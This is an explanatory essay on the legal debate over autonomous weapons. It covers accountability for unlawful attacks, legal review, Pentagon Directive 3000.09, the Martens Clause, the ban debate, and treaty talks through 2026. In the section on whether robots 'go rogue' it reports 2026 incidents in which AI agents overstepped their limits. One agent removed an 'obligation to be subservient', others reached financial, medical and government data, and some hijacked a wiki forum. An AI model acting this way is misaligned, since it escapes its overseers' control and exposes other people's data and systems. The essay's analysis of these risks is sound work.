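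Under the reasonableness test, an attack can also be unlawful without being a crime. Schmitt and Thurnher write of prosecuting "recklessness or criminal misuse", and Human Rights Watch looks for intent or at least knowledge. A commander who carelessly leaves a weapon running for a day too long might break targeting law without meeting either standard. Thurnher does not say what penalty, if any, should follow.

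### The accountability gap

Human Rights Watch starts from the principle that a crime requires both a forbidden act and a guilty mind. A soldier who deliberately shoots a surrendering enemy meets both requirements. An autonomous weapon could perform the same act, but it has no intentions and punishment would mean nothing to it. The person who launched it may have intended nothing unlawful and been unable to foresee the attack. Many programmers may have worked on the weapon, and they and the operator can all blame one another.

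The doctrine of command responsibility, which punishes superiors who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, is hard to apply to autonomous weapons. A machine cannot commit a crime in the legal sense, and it may act too fast for anyone to stop it. A commander also has no duty to investigate until some alarming information arrives. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful act would count as a warning about every robot with the same programming. It foresees an "accountability-free period" until a warning comes. By contrast, a soldier can still go to prison for a crime that no superior could have foreseen.

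Some of this criticism doesn't apply to Thurnher, because he treats the people who program and launch the weapon as the subordinates, not the weapon itself. He could also reply that soldiers already kill civilians by honest mistake without committing a crime. The critics therefore need to show why a mistaken attack by an autonomous weapon differs from an accident with a mine.

In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow defines an autonomous weapon as one so complex that, even when it functions perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what or whom it will attack and why. Thurnher's mine exploded incorrectly, so an investigator can look for a fault. A learning system might kill civilians without any such fault, by applying what it has learned to a situation nobody anticipated. Bode and Huelss add that these weapons distribute agency among people and machines, and that decisive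 parts of that agency will probably be inaccessible to human reasoning. It may then be impossible to trace the deaths to any one person's decision.

A commander who knows that a weapon behaves erratically is reckless to send it near civilians, so its unpredictability is no excuse. The gap in responsibility is widest for well-tested weapons that rarely fail, because using them is reasonable. Suppose a weapon wrongly attacks civilians once in 1,000 missions, and a commander could reasonably use it despite that risk. If a state sends it on 10,000 missions, the state should expect about ten wrongful attacks. No commander could have known which missions would go wrong, but whoever approved the weapon for general use could have predicted the total.

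### A careful commander

Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon against armoured vehicles in a valley whose residents are believed to have left two days earlier. The weapon has passed thorough tests and the legal review that states must carry out before using a new weapon. The commander limits it to the valley and to two hours of operation. But a few families have stayed, and they drive out on tractors covered with steel plates to protect against shrapnel. The weapon mistakes the tractors for armoured vehicles and kills nine people. The weapon worked as designed, but no test had included a situation like this.

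In Thurnher's 2012 view, the state answers for the deaths and the law does not require anyone else to. Nobody is criminally responsible under the 2013 rules either, because nobody programmed the weapon to commit a crime, knowingly sent it among civilians or ignored a warning. Schmitt and Thurnher note that states must investigate possible war crimes, so the commander would have to explain the decision but would probably be cleared. The 2014 test gives the same result because the deployment and its two-hour limit were both reasonable, though a two-week limit might not have been.

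For Human Rights Watch, this is the accountability gap, because nine people are dead and nobody can be punished. O'Connell would not have allowed the attack unless a person had decided to fire at or very near the time of impact. That person might have noticed the families. But an honest mistake is not normally a war crime, so a person who also mistook the tractors for military vehicles might still be guilty of nothing, even under her rule.

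The case changes if the commander sends the same unaltered weapon into the next valley a day later, knowing what happened and knowing that families may have stayed there too. Schmitt and Thurnher could now call the deployment reckless. Human Rights Watch would still see obstacles to a prosecution, but the commander could no longer claim the danger was unforeseeable.

### The state and the civil courts

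Human Rights Watch accepts that assigning responsibility to the state that used the weapon would be relatively easy and may change the state's conduct. It objects that punishing individuals is what deters others and gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty person condemned. This objection is persuasive when an individual has behaved badly. For the rare failures of a well-tested weapon, the state seems the better party to hold responsible, because it chose to accept the error rate and can withdraw the weapon.

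The families in the valley would still struggle to get anything from an American court. According to Human Rights Watch, the US government is immune from suits over policy decisions, combat activities and harm in foreign countries, and contractors share much of this protection. A defect would also be hard to prove, because the law permits some incidental civilian deaths and a death alone does not show that the weapon failed. But these obstacles existed before autonomous weapons. The same immunity prevented the heirs of passengers on the airliner shot down by the *Vincennes* from suing the United States, even though people had decided to fire.

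A state could instead compensate victims without requiring proof of fault, as some schemes do for vaccine injuries. Human Rights Watch doubts that many governments would agree, and does not regard compensation as accountability. The armed forces could also name someone in advance to answer for whatever the weapon does. An article in Defense One (2015) points out that this would solve the accountability problem but might be unfair to the person named. In the valley, it would mean punishing a commander who had done nothing wrong.

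### Will robots "go rogue"?

Much of the dispute depends on what people can foresee. In 2013 Schmitt and Thurnher confidently predicted that robots will not "go rogue". They accepted that weapons might malfunction, like a missile that loses its guidance, and that enemies might tamper with them, but they dismissed the idea of machines "taking on a life of their own" as a Hollywood invention. They cited a 2012 interview at the US Naval Research Laboratory. In the same article they expected future weapons to learn from their surroundings and make decisions in complex situations, which should have made them less confident.

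In 2026 the AI company OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents involving its AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on computers and are not weapons. In September, Forlini (2026) covered six cases in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, including one in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* described the six in milder terms. In October, Forlini reported four more, involving financial, medical and government data, in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). OpenAI called two of these "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. It did not disclose another incident, in which its agents hijacked a German wiki forum. Reuters revealed that one, according to MacDonald (2026) in *OpenAI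 responds after report exposed another incident*.

The incidents are weak evidence of how often a weapon would exceed its orders, because a weapon with a list of targets, a boundary and a time limit has fewer ways to do so than a general-purpose agent with access to other people's computers. They are still evidence against the flat prediction that autonomous systems will not go rogue. Schmitt and Thurnher allowed for breakdowns and enemy tampering, but did not take seriously the possibility that a working system might act in ways its makers had not intended.

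The disclosures also affect who is responsible under Thurnher's own rules. In 2013 a commander might have said that nobody could have foreseen such behaviour. A commander who now launches a weapon running on similar software has had public warning, and would find it harder to argue that deploying it without testing for such behaviour was reasonable.

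## Should autonomous weapons be banned?

Thurnher opposes a ban. He and Schmitt wrote *Out of the Loop* largely in reply to *Losing Humanity*, the November 2012 report in which Human Rights Watch called for a ban. They argue that existing law, reviews of new weapons and national policy can control autonomous weapons without a new treaty. Most states in the Geneva talks on the subject now want binding rules, but the main military powers do not.

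### The case for a ban

In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic called for a treaty against developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons. They did not propose banning systems with less autonomy. Most of their case was legal. They argued that the weapons could not comply with the rules of distinction, proportionality and military necessity, that nobody could fairly be held responsible for an unlawful killing, and that the weapons might violate the Martens Clause, a treaty provision which protects people under "principles of humanity" and "public conscience" where no specific rule applies.

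They also argued that the weapons would remove safeguards that don't come from law. A soldier may hold fire out of compassion. A dictator who orders troops to shoot at a crowd risks their refusal, but machines would not refuse. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that emotion also drives atrocities, as in Rwanda and the Balkans. That is a fair answer about soldiers in battle, but it doesn't address the case of a dictator whose troops might refuse his orders.

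In April 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, recommended a moratorium, rather than a ban, on testing and deploying autonomous weapons until states agreed on a legal framework. He also argued that machines, which have no morality and cannot die, should not have power over human life and death. This argument from human dignity applies even to a machine that never mistakes a civilian for a soldier, so better sensors would not resolve the objection. Its difficulty is that an artillery crew also knows nothing about the individuals it kills. Defenders can reply that a person at least decided to shell that position, but then they are objecting to how the machine selects targets, and they need to explain why that is an affront to dignity when shelling is not.

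Human Rights Watch's later report, *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), treats dignity as a principle of human rights law, alongside the rights to life, privacy and peaceful assembly. It covers the use of autonomous weapons by police as well as in war.

In his January 2013 guide, Thurnher asked international lawyers to keep policy, moral and ethical arguments separate from purely legal ones. That division requires him to answer the claims about targeting rules, accountability and the Martens Clause, and he does. He sets aside the moral argument about dignity, and the human rights version of that argument falls outside his subject, the law of armed conflict. He therefore says little to address the objections of people who oppose the weapons because of what it means for a machine to kill a person.

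### The reply

Schmitt (2013) responded first, on his own, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, published that February. He calls Human Rights Watch's reports "deservedly influential" but rejects most of this one. His main complaint is that it confuses weapons that are unlawful in themselves with unlawful uses of lawful weapons. *Out of the Loop* grew out of his article and appeared three months later. Both articles call a ban "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense".

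Schmitt also argues that if Human Rights Watch is right about the weapons, they are already unlawful under customary law, even without a ban. This is correct, but a treaty would still be useful because it can stop a state from building the weapon, whereas rules about use take effect when somebody attacks. Custom already forbids biological weapons, and states still concluded a treaty in 1972 against developing, producing and stockpiling them.

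*Out of the Loop* also makes several policy arguments. One is that a ban is premature because no such weapon had "even left the drawing board" and critics were guessing at its form. The same uncertainty weakens the case against a ban, since nobody could yet show that the weapons would spare civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher also predict that nations will "clamour" for the weapons once the technology exists. If a ban is too early before anyone has built them, and states will not give them up afterwards, there is very little time in which a ban could be both justified and possible. Pope Leo XIV and humanitarian groups made a similar point about timing in 2026 when they urged states to act before the weapons become too common to regulate easily, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

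The article's best argument against a ban rests on the duty to choose the available weapon that least harms civilians. Suppose a commander expects an attack by a piloted aircraft to kill three civilians and an attack by an autonomous one to kill one. If both are available and equally effective, the commander must send the autonomous aircraft. If a treaty has banned it, the commander may lawfully send the piloted one, provided three deaths are not excessive, and two more civilians die because of the ban. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that an autonomous weapon might harm fewer civilians because it has more precise sensors, carries non-lethal weapons that available manned systems lack, or makes better decisions in a dangerous or fast-changing environment.

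This argument depends on the autonomous weapon being safer. If it is, the argument works against a total ban but less well against a narrower one. A treaty that allowed autonomous attacks on missiles and tanks but prohibited them on people would keep much of the benefit. Non-lethal weapons also don't need autonomy, since a force could mount them on a remotely controlled vehicle.

Schmitt and Thurnher also argue that states would not agree to a ban. States make the law of armed conflict by weighing military needs against humanitarian concerns, and Schmitt and Thurnher expect none to give up a weapon before learning what it can do. The obvious counterexample is the 1995 protocol against lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, which states adopted before anyone had fielded such lasers. Schmitt and Thurnher call it the only contemporary case, and they consider it a weak precedent because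 states gave up very little, since a laser that blinds temporarily can generally serve the same purpose. Autonomous weapons have no such substitute where an enemy has jammed the communications link.

This is a sensible prediction about how governments behave, though it gives no reason to think a ban would be wrong. It also suggests that states may more readily accept a prohibition on particular uses of autonomy if other weapons can do the same job.

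### Legal review and Pentagon policy

Schmitt and Thurnher rely on the targeting rules and two checks before any attack, instead of a ban. The first check is legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine, while studying, developing or acquiring a new weapon, whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Schmitt and Thurnher think customary law also requires the United States to review a weapon, but only before using it. American policy goes further and requires one review before formal development and another before fielding. A significant modification requires a further review, which partly addresses Human Rights Watch's concern that a state might later arm a harmless robot.

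Lawyers who review a weapon ask whether a specific rule forbids it, whether it causes superfluous injury, and whether a force can direct it at a military target. They consider the use the state intends, not every possible misuse. They generally leave out proportionality and precautions, because these depend on the circumstances of each attack. Schmitt and Thurnher concede that a review therefore judges the weapon rather than any particular use of it, and they doubt that the review requirement will hold back autonomous weapons as a class.

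The review's limited scope is a bigger problem for an autonomous weapon than for a rifle. A soldier firing a rifle applies the rules that the review left out, but an autonomous weapon's software applies some of them itself, through preset limits on civilian harm and on doubt about the target. If engineers set those limits during development, the limits are part of the weapon's design, yet the review Schmitt and Thurnher describe would not normally test them for proportionality. A commander would then have to catch an unreasonable limit before launch. Reviewers could close much of this gap by checking whether the built-in limits suit the weapon's intended use.

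Review is even harder if a weapon keeps learning afterward, because its behavior may change without any engineer modifying it. A force would have to freeze the software or keep testing it, and Schmitt and Thurnher do not say which.

The second check is national policy. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, within days of Human Rights Watch's report. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2012 version let the armed forces use three kinds of system without special approval:

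- Semi-autonomous weapons, provided that one on an unmanned vehicle does not choose new targets by itself after losing its communications link.
- Human-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, provided they do not select humans as targets.
- Autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers.

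Any other weapon needed approval from two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and again before fielding. The officials had to confirm, among other things, that tests covered realistic conditions and possible enemy countermeasures, and that the weapon would finish its attacks in the time the commander intended or, if it couldn't, would stop or ask for instructions. These requirements address some dangers that a legal review misses.

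The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023 and kept both the standard of human judgement and the senior review. In July 2026 Just Security published a call to update, but not overhaul, the directive's definitions. The directive never banned autonomous weapons, it binds only the American armed forces, and the Pentagon can rewrite it on its own. Schmitt and Thurnher expected policy restrictions to change "in lock step" with the technology. Supporters of a treaty could cite that sentence as a reason for one, because a government may relax its own policy just when the weapons become useful.

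### Does the Martens Clause add anything?

The Martens Clause first appeared in an 1899 Hague treaty and is now in Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I. Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross say legal reviews should test new weapons against it. In their view, a weapon might satisfy every specific rule and still offend humanity or the public conscience.

Schmitt and Thurnher read the Martens Clause as a fallback for gaps in the law, because it applies to cases "not covered by this Protocol or by other international agreements". The gaps were large in 1899, but states have since restricted incendiary weapons, mines and cluster munitions, and the general rules on attacks apply to every weapon, including autonomous ones. Schmitt and Thurnher think there is an "exceptionally low" chance that a future weapon would satisfy all of this law and be unlawful under the clause alone.

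The Martens Clause applies to cases that treaties don't cover, and the disagreement is about what counts as coverage. Human Rights Watch argued in *Heed the Call* (2018) that the clause applies to autonomous weapons because no treaty deals specifically with them. Schmitt and Thurnher think the general rules are enough. But if general rules cover every weapon, the clause could hardly ever matter for a new one, and the International Court of Justice, in a 1996 opinion that Schmitt and Thurnher quote, called it an effective means of dealing with the rapid evolution of military technology.

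Even if the Martens Clause applies, as Human Rights Watch argues, somebody has to decide what the public conscience forbids, and governments disagree about that. A military lawyer reviewing a weapon could not easily conclude from opinion polls and diplomatic speeches that it is illegal. The clause therefore gives campaigners a good reason to ask for a treaty, but it is weak evidence that the law already prohibits autonomous weapons.

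### Regulation without a ban

Anderson (2017), in *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems–But Not Cyber-Weapons?*, describes proposals ranging from a new treaty that would ban the weapons totally before they arrive to regulation through the reviews that the law already requires. Under the second approach, states and their armed forces would gradually develop shared norms, which a later treaty might codify. Thurnher was close to this second position in 2013. He moved slightly in 2014, when he accepted that the law might need to develop.

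That brought him nearer to Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, and Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law department. They also call a ban misguided, but they accept more readily than he does that autonomous weapons have special features that make the existing law hard to apply. They propose to adapt the law through a three-tiered process covering development, deployment and use. Covering use matters because legal review leaves it out. In *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, Anderson and Waxman (2017) also discuss the ethics, which Thurnher had set aside.

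The Red Cross's position has moved further from Thurnher's. Schmitt and Thurnher drew several times on its 2011 report, in which it advised careful analysis before drawing conclusions and said that the crucial question about new technologies was the circumstances of their use. It also observed that robots, unlike soldiers, do not act from self-interest or grief for dead comrades. In 2021, after a decade of study, the Red Cross asked states to adopt new binding rules. These would prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. They would also limit the targets, area, duration and situations of use of other autonomous weapons, and require human supervision.

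Many of these limits resemble Thurnher's own. In 2012 he advised commanders to keep the weapons away from civilians and to keep a human override, and *Out of the Loop* makes limits on area and time part of the legal analysis. The Red Cross would turn such conditions into general obligations, while Thurnher leaves most of them to a commander's judgement in each case. They differ most on targeting people. Thurnher would allow an autonomous attack on soldiers if the weapon could tell them from civilians well enough for the place where it was used, but the Red Cross would not allow it at all.

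### The record up to December 2026

The claim that nothing had left the drawing board was out of date within a decade. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in 2020, programmed to attack without a data link to their operator. The panel did not establish that the drones had killed anyone. Similar doubt often remains about Heller's cases from other wars. By November 2026 governments were also worried about Sudan and the Middle East, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). ABC News reported that activists had told reporters that drones able to strike independently had appeared in select instances but had not been widely deployed.

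Schmitt and Thurnher wanted states to understand autonomous weapons better before deciding whether to ban them. Use in war has taught states less than the two might have hoped, because reports seldom establish what the weapon did without human control or how many civilians it harmed. States could cite this lack of understanding to keep calling a ban premature for a long time.

Thurnher's 2012 advice that the United States commit itself to autonomous targeting has also gained some support. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*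 (Vincent, 2026). The command's name does not show how much of the targeting its machines would do.

Schmitt and Thurnher correctly called an international consensus on a ban "highly implausible". They also thought it improbable that any state "would seriously consider banning them" until states understood the weapons better. This prediction has proved less accurate. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on the weapons and only three voted against. A year later the United States and Russia both opposed a similar resolution, which passed easily. Such resolutions are not binding, though, and a state can vote for more talks without accepting a ban.

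The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which includes the blinding-laser protocol, held its review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Halfway through, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The states that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop an agreement.

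The most detailed account is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by a supporter of a treaty. Most states backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft suggested that the new text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Human Rights Watch had argued with Schmitt and Thurnher over the same issue, whether existing law was enough. Early on Saturday, Russia still reportedly rejected the word "negotiate" and any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". The conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, but left open whether it would be binding.

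Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. States negotiated the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions that way, and the United States joined neither. A treaty of that kind does not need consensus, so it could be adopted even if the forecast in *Out of the Loop* is correct, but it would not bind the powers that did not join.

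In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement does not cover the robots with conventional munitions that Thurnher writes about.
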